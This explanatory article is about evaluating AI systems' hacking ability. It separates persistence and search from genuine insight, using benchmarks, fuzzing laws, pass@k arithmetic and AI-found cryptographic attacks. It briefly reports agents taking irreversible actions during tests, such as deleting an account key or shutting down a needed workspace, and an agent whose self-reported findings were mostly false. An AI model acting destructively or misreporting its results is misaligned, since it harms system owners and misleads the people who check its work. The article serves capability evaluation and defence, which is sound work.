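# Persistence and ingenuity in tests of AI hacking ability

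## What are the two ways an AI can succeed at hacking?

Hacking a computer system means getting into it, or making it do something, without its owner's permission. AI companies and government institutes test how well AI systems can do this and usually report the result as a single number, such as the number of flaws found, the number of challenges solved, or a place in a ranking.

Suppose two AI systems each report forty security flaws. One checked every page of several thousand websites for mistakes that engineers have known about for decades, such as a password file that any visitor can open. The other studied how websites let people reset forgotten passwords, discovered a new way to attack the process, and found forty websites where the attack works. Someone who sees only the number of flaws can't tell which system found them, because the number doesn't include how many places the system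 looked or whether the kind of flaw was already known.

The difference between persistence and ingenuity affects who is in danger. A company that has fixed every familiar mistake has little to fear from a system that checks many websites for those mistakes, but it may still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody has considered. Persistence also grows predictably with spending, since anyone can check twice as many websites by paying for twice as much computing, but nobody knows what twice as many new ideas would cost. Real systems combine the two abilities, and even the one with the new idea had to try it on many websites to get to forty.

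### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a security flaw, either in software or in the way someone has set it up. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to cause harm. An attacker who knows of a vulnerability may still lack an exploit. Many flaws only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine is separate and often harder work.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) uses a standard model that divides an attack into seven stages. The attacker researches the target, prepares malicious code, delivers it, exploits a vulnerability, installs software that stays on the machine, controls the machine remotely, and finally carries out the attack's goal, such as copying files. An AI system that is good at one stage can be useless at the next.

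Security people sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, so they have no patch for it. Finding one can take an expert months, but a zero-day need not involve any new idea. It may be a textbook mistake in part of a program that nobody had checked. An N-day is a flaw that somebody has already disclosed, usually with a patch. N-days stay dangerous because many organisations patch late, while attackers can read the disclosure the day it appears. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* (May 2025) that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation.

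Engineers assume that some flaws will always remain, so they build in defences, called mitigations, that make flaws harder to exploit. A sandbox confines a program, so an attacker who takes it over can reach little else. Address randomisation puts a program's data in a different place in memory each time it starts, so an attacker can't easily predict where the data is. A hardened target is a system whose owner has fixed the known weaknesses and turned on the mitigations.

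### What the tests are for

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called a harness, lets it issue a command, read the result and choose the next command. The harness gives the model tools, divides the work and checks results. The one in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lets the model run commands and scripts and search the web, and prompts it to think about its plan and adjust it. A good part of an AI system's persistence comes from the harness, since a simple loop can restart a model for as long as someone pays for it.

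A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, in this case hacking. Developers run these tests to decide what protection a model needs. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, each of the Forum's member firms has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards. Test results can lead a company to conclude that a model may have reached a threshold. Before releasing its model Astra, for example, OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The thresholds reflect a concern with uplift,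 the extra harm an attacker could do with an AI system compared with existing means.

Four kinds of test supply most of the evidence. In a capture-the-flag contest, the player breaks into a deliberately weak system and proves it by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. In a bug bounty, companies pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in their real products, and the platforms that run these programs rank the outsiders. In an exploit benchmark, the AI system gets a known vulnerability and tries to build a working exploit for it. In an open-ended test, the AI system gets a goal, such as taking over a network, but the designers haven't planted any flaws for it to find.

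### Coverage and insight

Coverage means succeeding by trying more targets or paths, making more attempts, or keeping at it for longer. (It is different from "code coverage", the share of a program that its tests have run.) It comes in three forms. Breadth means more targets, such as running the same check on ten thousand servers instead of ten. Repetition means more attempts at one target, each starting afresh. This helps because a language model's behavior varies between runs, so a small chance of success on each run can add up to a large one over many. Persistence means longer attempts, such as spending three days on one line of work where a person would have stopped after an afternoon.

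Persistence helps little if a system keeps repeating the same mistake. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) reported that the company's model Opus 4 was much better at changing its approach "instead of persisting with failed, unchanging approaches". The model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested would get stuck in loops, trying minor variations of what had just failed, so more time would only have led to more loops.

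The attacks of autumn 2026 are close to a pure case of coverage. Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers ran agent software designed for testing defences, using cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency found nothing in the tools that a typical attacker could not already get. The tools were fast, cheap and exhaustive, and they adjusted immediately after a failed attempt. They could find in minutes a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

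An AI succeeds by insight when its success comes from an idea that was not already available as a known flaw or a documented technique. The password-reset attack in the opening example would qualify. It is harder to say how new the idea has to be, since most ideas in hacking borrow from earlier ones, but even this rough definition excludes two things that people easily mistake for insight.

One way is craft, the skilled use of known techniques. An experienced locksmith can open more doors in a day than an apprentice with the same picks, without inventing anything. In hacking, craft means picking the right known technique early, getting the commands right and noticing when an approach won't work. It can look like brilliance, particularly when the agent chains several ordinary steps together.

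The other way is recall, which means remembering a published flaw or solution. Language models train on enormous amounts of public text, including vulnerability reports and contestants' accounts of how they solved old challenges. A model trained on the answer may produce in seconds what took its discoverer a month. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to guard against this by using challenges that had never been public.

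The per-attempt success rate, which is the chance that one independent run solves a given task, does not show whether a model succeeded by having new ideas. Suppose a new model solves a task on half its runs, while the old one solved it on one run in twenty. Making more attempts can't explain the gain, because the rate counts each run separately. New ideas could explain it, but so could craft, recall, or, if the new model's runs were longer, persistence.

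People who model cyber risk already separate the number of attacks from the chance that each succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability that it succeeds without. A rise from 10 to 30 percent is an efficacy uplift of 3. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could add, and for the three lower tiers of attacker it counts both extra attacks and a better chance of success in each. This separation is useful because it isolates the effect of volume. But the success rate still combines craft, recall and insight, and a defender would want to know which of them had changed it.

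### Earlier versions of the distinction

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar distinction in March 2025. They called it "capability uplift" when AI improves attackers' skills, so that more people can launch sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift" when AI increases the scale and speed of attacks. They listed new risks from autonomous systems separately. Throughput uplift is close to coverage, but capability uplift is much broader than insight because it includes beginners becoming able to do what only professionals could, even if every technique they use is twenty years old.

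Their test began with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. From these they picked seven typical kinds of attack, and then the stages of each that took attackers the most time, effort or skill. Fifty capture-the-flag challenges covered those stages. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, had thirty interactions per challenge, each a single command. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges.

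| Difficulty | Solved | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (can the model follow basic instructions?) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy (common vulnerabilities in new contexts) | 4 | 8 |
| Medium (several steps) | 4 | 28 |
| Hard (several insights combined) | 1 | 12 |

The model often mistyped commands or fell back on generic strategies, which hurt it most on tasks that called for creativity. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale and did not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The fifty challenges are mainly evidence for the claim about breakthrough capabilities. They present one target at a time, so they cannot measure how many targets an attacker could reach, and their limit of thirty commands leaves little room for persistence. The evidence for added speed and scale comes more from records of how attackers were already using AI.

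The finding no longer describes current models. By November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the same 12 hard challenges. Google's testers made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if one attempt succeeded, so the rise from 1 to 11 reflects both a better model and an unknown amount of repetition. The same model solved none of 13 new challenges that required an attack from start to finish. A year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run.

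That result came out one week after the NCSC said attackers were exploiting nothing new. The two are compatible because AISI was testing some of the strongest models available, with their safeguards switched off, while the NCSC was describing what criminals and others do with cheaper ones. In an assessment of the years to 2027, the NCSC likewise expected AI to make intrusions more numerous and more damaging by improving existing techniques, "rather than creating novel threat vectors". This forecast about attacks would hold even if the best models could devise many new techniques, as long as the old ones kept working.

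The security writer Bruce Schneier names four ways AI can outperform people: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* (2023) applied these words to his fears about AI hackers. Schneier and Nathan Sanders defined them for AI in general in *Where AI Provides Value*, a June 2025 essay on the blog Schneier on Security. Speed is doing a task faster than people can, scale is doing it in millions of places at once, scope is doing more kinds of task than any one person could, and sophistication is taking more factors into account than a human can. In October 2025, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that an AI agent needs to excel in only one of the four to be useful to an attacker.

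Speed and scale both increase coverage, and scope is mostly craft spread over many fields. Sophistication seems closest to insight, but it can also come from coverage. One of Schneier and Sanders's own examples is Deep Blue, the 1990s chess computer, which won by looking a dozen or more moves ahead and so trying more paths than its opponent could. The October essay says AI agents sometimes surpass elite human hackers in sophistication, but much of its evidence consists of counts, such as the 54 new vulnerabilities that seven competing teams found in four hours of computing. Clive Robinson, a commenter on the blog, objected the same morning that "sophistication" here didn't have to mean more than doing known things faster and at greater scale, and the count of 54 doesn't show whether he was right.

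Schneier and Sanders point out a tradeoff that the simpler divisions leave out, which is that with a fixed amount of computing power, one generally has to give up some scale to get more sophistication. In a hacking test, testers can use the same computing power for a thousand short attempts or ten long ones, and a model may look quite different depending on which they choose.

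## What counts as a new idea in hacking?

Before crediting a system with insight, a tester has to decide how new an idea must be. The question also matters outside the laboratory, since OpenAI's safety framework uses "novel" in one of its danger thresholds. Security researchers apply the word to anything from an old mistake in an unexpected place to a theorem about encryption. Four grades of novelty cover most cases:

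1. A new instance of a known kind of flaw. Nobody had found this particular flaw, but textbooks describe the mistake behind it.
2. A new combination of known techniques. Every step is familiar, but nobody had put these steps together.
3. A new technique, such as a general way round a mitigation, that attackers can use again elsewhere.
4. A new class of attack, or a mathematical result, that weakens a whole family of systems.

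New techniques and new classes of attack count as insight, but a new instance of a known type does not, however valuable it is. Whether new combinations count is disputed, and much of the best work by AI systems is of this kind.

### New instances

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe using AI agents to search for bugs in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones. They found around 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs now have entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One bug, which took one line to fix, had been in the code for over four years. If someone added a network connection to a group at exactly the wrong moment, the kernel treated two connections in turn as the last one in the group and released the same piece of memory twice. Programmers have known for decades about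 both kinds of error, relying on information that has just changed and releasing memory twice.

Fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes, had been running on the kernel since 2016 without finding this flaw. They prioritise input that reaches new parts of the code, but this flaw depended on timing between two parts that would each look thoroughly tested. The agent showed skill in working out that the two parts were related and pointing a fuzzer at them.

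The search of XNU, the kernel in Apple's products, was closer to pure coverage. The team's prompts paired each part of the kernel with each common type of memory error, and the agents worked through the combinations. One of the flaws they found was a reversed check. A comment said to reuse a storage area if it was large enough, but the line below reused it when it was too small. Anyone who read those lines while looking for that type of error would have seen it, yet the mistake shipped in September 2023 and Apple didn't fix it until March 2026. Because the prompts named the types of flaw in advance, almost anything this search found was bound to be a new instance of a known type.

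The software's maintainers are well placed to judge a flaw, because they can reproduce the crash, compare it with existing reports, and write a patch. For example, the agents found some flaws that Apple had already fixed, because the source code it publishes lags behind the version on people's devices. But maintainers can tell only whether a flaw is real and whether someone had already reported it, not how much thought went into finding it.

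### New combinations and Heelan's experiment

The most useful example of a new combination comes from Sean Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026). Heelan, a security researcher, tested whether AI agents could write working exploits for a zero-day vulnerability in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. Heelan's own AI agent had found the vulnerability earlier, so the models had no published exploit to recall.

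Heelan built agents on two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and gave them six scenarios with different mitigations, restrictions and goals. In one scenario the exploit had to open a command line, and in another it had to write a file. Each agent got ten runs of up to 30 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) each. A full run with Opus 4.5 cost about $30. The agents read the source code, used a debugger and learned from their errors, and they solved most of the challenges in under an hour. They produced more than 40 distinct exploits in total. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

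In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write specified text to a specified file. Heelan had turned on address randomisation, a sandbox and several other mitigations, including a shadow stack, which is a protected record of where each function should return. Heelan had also removed the parts of QuickJS that handle files. GPT-5.2 found a way to chain seven function calls through the routine that runs when a program exits. This took just over three hours and 50 million tokens. The successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

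Heelan concluded that none of the exploits broke a mitigation in a new and general way. They all used known flaws in the mitigations, or known gaps in how people deploy them. Heelan did consider the overall chains new, but for most of them this is true almost by definition, since nobody can have written an exploit for a flaw that nobody knew about. Every zero-day exploit is new in this sense, so this kind of novelty means little. The seven-call chain is a better candidate for a new idea. It was new to Heelan, who could not find it described online but would not be surprised if professional exploit developers or capture-the-flag players knew it and had never written it down.

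A search of prior work can therefore show that a combination is old, but finding no match doesn't quite show that it is new. Showing the exploit to several experienced exploit developers would help, because they remember tricks that were never made public. The model's developer could also search the training data for something similar, which outsiders can't do.

Heelan also notes that human exploit developers use the same gaps and don't typically invent a new break of a mitigation for each exploit. If professionals rarely need new techniques, an AI system's failure to produce any is weak evidence that it is safe. A test that credited only new techniques would also give most human experts no credit for most of their work.

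### New techniques

Return-oriented programming is a good example of a new technique that people invented. Many systems refuse to run code from the areas of memory that hold data, so an attacker gains nothing by putting code there. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed how to get round this by stringing together short pieces of code that the program already contains. The method worked against many programs, and engineers had to design new defences, including the shadow stack in Heelan's hardest scenario.

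The nearest AI equivalents come from cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks by its model Claude Mythos Preview, each of which cost roughly $100,000 in computing. One was on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The version studied has ten rounds of scrambling, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate the full cipher's safety margin. The best attacks on seven rounds build an enormous table and then look values up in it. At one stage, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos devised a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further savings the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its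 predecessors.

This is a new technique, though a much narrower one than Shacham's. It improves one line of attack on one weakened cipher, and the attack remains impractical, since the earlier work it builds on assumes that the attacker can have 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted. This makes the result hard to judge, because nobody can test it by running the attack and someone has to check the mathematics instead. Mythos took about a week to find the improvement. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, and the company also consulted academics.

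The other attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate in a US government competition for methods that quantum computers can't break. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in its underlying mathematics would be able to attack it, but not whether one could be found efficiently. Mythos found one after about 60 hours of work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, which is about 67 million times fewer. The Hacker News (2026) gives Anthropic's estimates for the next size up, where the number fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and the attack remains impractical.

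Here HAWK's own designers could judge the attack. Anthropic sent it to them in June, and *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS*, a company newsletter from qtonicquantum, reports that HAWK's public withdrawal came 17 hours after public disclosure. A withdrawal is strong evidence that an attack is correct and that it matters, but not that it is new. An earlier proof had already shown what to look for, and Mythos found it. HAWK therefore ranks somewhat lower for novelty than the damage would suggest.

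None of these judges can assess a result they haven't seen. On 2 December 2026, Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that US security agencies had said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Until someone publishes the methods, outsiders can't tell whether they are a new class of attack or a very good search for old mistakes.

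### A result that weakens a whole family

The clearest example of the highest grade so far is an algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026. Unreleased Claude models found it, according to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026). The algorithm concerns lattice cryptography, the leading replacement for the encryption that quantum computers are expected to break.

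A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies on certain problems about these grids being extremely hard, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Practical systems use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity allows shorter keys but might also help an attacker. It hadn't helped much in practice, and Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks essentially ignore the structure. The new algorithm exploits it, but requires a quantum computer.

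The effect depends on the number of blocks in a structured lattice, k, and the size of each block, n. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the algorithm's running time, leaving out minor factors, as n raised to the power of log n times some polynomial in k. (CIRG is the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, several of whom received the results from Anthropic two weeks early.) If k stays fixed, this grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. With n to the power log₂ n as a simple stand-in for the running time, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises it from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². Making the blocks bigger therefore adds much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

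Those figures only illustrate how the computation grows, and the attack actually needs much more. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what it needs against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the two US standards concerned. CIRG called the scale "galactic". The best earlier attacks are also far from practical, but they need vastly less computation. The standards also happen to gain strength by increasing k while keeping n at 256, and the algorithm is weakest when k grows.

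CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising the current standards. It advised organisations to continue adopting them, at the highest security level each application can support, because far smaller quantum computers would break the older systems they replace. It expects someone to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will compromise the standards. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster.

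Experts had long been uneasy about structured lattices. In June 2026 the cr.yp.to blog (2026) warned that no expert would now advocate relying on ideal lattices, a closely related kind, as a foundation for security. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson recalls asking people in 2022 why they didn't simply accept larger keys in exchange for less structure. Although the suspicion was old, the algorithm was new. In *Now It Can Be Told*, posted before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) expected it to be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally, and declared that the structured problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Once the paper was out, Aaronson added a qualification, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the computation required also rises exponentially with a polynomial in k, so the effect on real encryption might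 depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that part.

Hacking benchmarks do not test for results like this. In a capture-the-flag contest or an exploit benchmark, a system succeeds by breaking into something. An algorithm that needs a quantum computer nobody has built, and that would still be far too slow against the encryption people use, would score zero. Anthropic and academics at three universities have built a separate cryptography benchmark, CryptanalysisBench, which tests how well models attack a collection of ciphers.

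### Can enough search replace insight?

Some people doubt that coverage and insight are really different. On this view, an expert who suddenly sees the answer has only searched efficiently, skipping thousands of bad options that a slower searcher would have to try. A system that can try them all will reach the same answer without any sudden insight.

Heelan's experiment is the best practical evidence for this view, although Heelan makes a narrower claim. He expects that a group's ability to break into systems will soon depend on how many tokens it can process, not how many hackers it employs. As the challenges got harder, using more tokens kept producing solutions, and Heelan reached the limit of his budget before he found the limit of the models' ability. For this approach to work, the agent must be able to explore possible solutions by itself, competently enough to make sensible choices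 along the way, and it must have a fast, accurate, automatic way to check whether it has succeeded. Exploit development meets both conditions. In *Rising From the Ashes*, Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an exploit is difficult to build but that checking whether it works is usually easy and unambiguous, so an agent can keep trying. They add that one agent can draw on knowledge of browsers, operating systems and cryptographic protocols at once, while human experts mostly specialise. That should let an agent search more combinations.

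Heelan is less sure about work inside a live network, where a wrong move can get the intruder noticed and thrown out. An agent can't try a thousand approaches if the first bad one ends the operation, so even someone who believes in search would want an attacker who picks well the first time.

The opposing view is that some solutions lie outside anything a given system would try, so extra attempts are wasted. Bajaj and colleagues ran into something like this when they tried to turn their Linux flaw into an exploit. Releasing the memory twice set off one of the kernel's built-in checks, which stopped the program at once. Their agent spent two days trying to get round the check without success. Then a human expert realised that an unrelated part of the networking code could delay the second release long enough to be useful. Given this idea, the agent completed the remaining steps, with some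 more help choosing techniques.

One agent's failure over two days can't show that the idea was out of reach, though. A stronger model might have found it, or the same model might have on a tenth fresh start. Part of the team's own explanation also favours the other camp, because it describes the expert as a faster searcher. The agent tried public techniques and discovered that they didn't fit only when it hit an error, whereas a trained expert could rule them out beforehand. The connection to an unrelated part of the kernel is harder to describe as faster searching, since the agent's mistake there was about where to look.

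The AES attack is a better test because Anthropic published so much about how it happened. At first Claude would not seriously try, and reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied cipher. Running those early sessions a thousand more times would probably have produced similar reports. An Anthropic researcher then told it, in a handful of short messages, to stop looking for easy results, stay with AES and find something worth publishing. The messages contained no cryptography beyond the choice of target. Claude found the Möbius Bridge after three days and several hundred million tokens. In the session that produced it, Claude read what earlier agents had tried, proposed and rejected several transformations, and then found the one that worked.

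This case partly supports both camps. The system would not have tried the idea under its first instructions, and more computing alone would not have helped. But with only some encouragement, the idea became one it could find, and what followed looks a lot like search. So whether a system would ever try an idea depends partly on the prompt and the harness, and a tester who changes them may turn an impossible task into one that only needs more computing.

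Something similar happened with HAWK on a smaller scale. Two of the AI workers investigated the key idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible. The other, whose judgement differed slightly, found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. Had the first worker been alone, more time would not have helped, because it had already ruled the idea out.

The dispute is also hard to settle in practice. More attempts help only if each has some chance of success, but no affordable experiment could distinguish a chance of one in a billion from zero. At Heelan's $30 a run, one success would cost about $30 billion on average. For a defender, an idea that would cost an attacker that much to find is effectively out of reach, at least until a better model makes it cheaper.

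On the evidence so far, search alone can find new instances, and it can contribute much to finding new combinations when the checking is automatic. QuickJS is at least ten times smaller and simpler than the equivalent programs in Chrome and Firefox, so when Heelan wrote, it was unclear how far this extended to harder targets. For new techniques, checking becomes a bottleneck. If a system generated a thousand plausible attacks on AES, people would have to do a thousand reviews, each taking months, unless the system could also tell the good attacks from the bad.

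The lattice algorithm would be the most interesting test, but CIRG's assessment doesn't report how many approaches the model tried before it found one that worked. CIRG did urge AI developers to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. Such records would show whether the model found the algorithm after many failures or only a few.

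## How can a test tell more effort from better ideas?

Records of failed attempts are useful because repetition follows a simple formula. Suppose a system solves a task on a fraction p of its runs. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. In every other case at least one run succeeds, and testers call the chance of this pass@k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

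If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, ten attempts give an 18 percent chance of at least one success, 35 give about even odds, and 100 give 87 percent.

Most tests contain many tasks, and p differs between them, so the score at k attempts is the average of pass@k over all the tasks. Two systems can reach the same average in different ways. For example, system A might have a 2 percent chance of solving any task on each attempt, while system B always solves 87 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest.

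| Attempts per task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 87% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |
| 100 | 87% | 87% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 87% |

A tester who allowed 100 attempts per task and published only the result would report a tie. But an attacker who gets one chance would much prefer B, while one who can try a thousand times would prefer A, because with enough attempts A can solve every task in the test and B still can't solve the ones it fails. These results don't show that B has better ideas, since it might have memorised the answers to 87 percent of the tasks.

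Skipping the averaging and putting a system's overall success rate into the formula gives too high a number unless every task is equally hard for the system. B's overall rate of 0.87, for example, would give a pass@100 of practically 100 percent, when the real figure is 87 percent. So a system's score at one attempt is not enough to predict its score at 100.

Real systems usually fall somewhere between A and B. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) ran each of six AI systems three times on 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws known to the testers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the company's Codex harness, found 16.1 percent of the flaws in an average run and 28.2 percent across all three runs. Three runs would have found about 41 percent if every flaw had the same 16.1 percent chance of turning up in each run, but only 16.1 percent if every run had found the same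 flaws, as B's would. The actual total of 28.2 percent is about halfway between those figures.

Of the 31 flaws GPT-5.5 found, 14 appeared in only one run, and the published rates imply that just five appeared in all three. One reason is that runs take different routes. In another part of the test, which simulates company networks, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a vulnerable server using Metasploit, a standard kit of ready-made exploits. In a different run, it wrote its own exploit and got in. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated attempts by language models, found that the share of problems solved at least once could keep rising over thousands of attempts.

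Failures are hard to interpret. A system with a 2 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 82 percent of the time, so a tester will usually record the task as unsolved. Even 100 straight failures are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a success rate of up to 3 percent, and a system with a 3 percent rate would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts.

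### Retrying one step

Most attacks have several steps, and a system may be able to retry a step within a single run. Suppose an attack needs ten steps, and a system succeeds at each of them half the time. If one failure ends the attack, the chance of completing it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent. If the system can instead try each step up to five times, its chance of getting past a step rises to 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9 percent. Its chance of getting past all ten is then 0.969¹⁰, or about 73 percent, even though each try is still only 50 percent likely to succeed.

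Retrying a failed step takes far fewer tries than restarting the whole attack. To succeed 73 percent of the time by restarting after every failure, the system would need to be prepared to restart up to about 1,330 times, and would make around 1,500 tries at individual steps on average. If it retries only the failed step, it makes about 17.

A more skilful system could complete the attack about as often without retries if it succeeded at each step 97 percent of the time. A tester couldn't tell the skilful system from the persistent one by the final score, but could do so from a log of how many times each system tried each step.

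### Where the formulas go wrong

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, that something reliably checks whether each one worked, and that the system can try again after a failure.

Fresh runs of one model against a freshly reset target are close to independent, but runs that share notes aren't. Shared notes can keep runs from repeating dead ends, as when the two AI workers on HAWK compared their conclusions, but they can also spread one run's mistake to all the others. Retries within a run are usually even less independent. If a step failed because the agent misunderstood the target, it may well fail five times for the same reason, and then 73 percent is too high.

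The checker matters more as the number of attempts grows. If a checker wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 100, then 100 attempts at a task the system can't solve will produce at least one false success 63 percent of the time. Agents' own reports can be far less reliable. In July, PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches web security, described a bug-hunting agent that Joseph Thacker and a partner had built over five months. About 80 percent of its raw findings were false. They added a second agent solely to disprove the findings, which reduced the figure to about 60 percent. In August, PentesterLab (2026) reported on a comparison in which pooling three runs substantially improved the results for most models but left people with more findings to check.

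Agents can make mistakes that they can't undo, as Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovery or Memorization?*. One agent was supposed to discover that a user could delete another user's login key, but it first deleted the key from the owner's account and had nothing left to test. Another shut down a workspace that it needed for its attack. Alarms can also end an attack, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, agents repeatedly attacked decoy machines, which defenders set up to catch intruders. A test that resets the target after each failure will overestimate what repetition could achieve against a defender who is watching.

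### Known flaws and new ones

Fuzzing, which means testing software with random input, is almost entirely repetition, and companies do it on a huge scale. By 2020 Google had been fuzzing its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines for over three years, and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser alone. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how much more a fuzzer finds with more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

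One study of fuzzing found that the benefit of adding machines depends on whether the fuzzer has already found the flaws. With twice as many machines, it finds the same flaws in half the time. On one set of programs, 512 machines would take less than a minute to cause the crashes that one machine caused in almost six hours. To find new flaws in the same time, however, the fuzzer might need to double the number of machines for each one.

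Böhme and Falk estimated the results for 512 machines by taking records of ordinary runs and dividing the times. This assumes that machines share what they learn instantly and without overhead, so they expected real costs to be higher. By contrast, *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a system that hands out work to fuzzers as they become free, and reports that its speed grew faster than the number of machines, a result that it suggests might threaten the law. But ten machines can hardly generate more than ten times as many inputs as one, so the extra speed presumably came from choosing better inputs. That would be an improvement in how the fuzzer searches, whereas Böhme and Falk were asking what happens when the same fuzzer does more.

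The law follows from how much p varies between flaws. Böhme and Falk's formula for the expected number of flaws a simple fuzzer finds after n inputs is the sum of pass@k over all the flaws, with n in place of k. Suppose random inputs hit one flaw in a program once in a thousand tries, another once in ten thousand, another once in a hundred thousand, and so on. Ten times as many machines will find the old flaws ten times sooner, but will find only about one new flaw in the same time. Real programs are less regular. On three of six programs that Böhme and Falk tested with one of the fuzzers, new discoveries came even more slowly than the law predicts, and on another they unexpectedly sped up for a while.

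This matters for benchmarks because most consist of flaws somebody has already found. If ten times as much computing lets a system finish a benchmark ten times faster, it would be a mistake to expect it to find ten times as many zero-days.

The formula applies to language models too, as long as their runs are independent. It is less clear whether new flaws also take exponentially more effort to find, because that depends on how p varies from flaw to flaw. For a model that reads the code, p can be very different from what it is for a program that generates random input. Bajaj and colleagues' agent, for example, found the Linux flaw that fuzzers had missed. An agent that keeps notes can also improve its chances as it goes. But a language model can't get nearly as far as a fuzzer by repetition alone. The fuzzers in Böhme and Falk's main experiment made more than a thousand attempts per second,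 while one full run in Heelan's experiment cost about $30. Most likely, any one model with fixed instructions runs into the same kind of diminishing returns, and a better model, prompt or harness starts a new curve.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) separates speed from creativity by modeling the rate at which a tester finds new flaws as a power law that falls over time. C sets the overall rate, and α sets how steeply it falls. A creative tester has a small α because it keeps finding new flaws after the easy ones have gone. If α is 1, the total number of flaws found grows with the logarithm of time, as in Böhme and Falk's law. The paper compares several testers, including an AI that is as creative as people but ten times faster, and concludes that more creative approaches find more flaws even if they are slower.

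A tester could plot the number of flaws found against the logarithm of the money spent. If a system became ten times cheaper to run but was otherwise unchanged, its curve would shift to the left and keep its shape. A change in shape would therefore mean that something besides cost had changed, such as how the system searches. The cause might be insight or more craft, since either would help a system keep finding flaws after the easy ones had gone.

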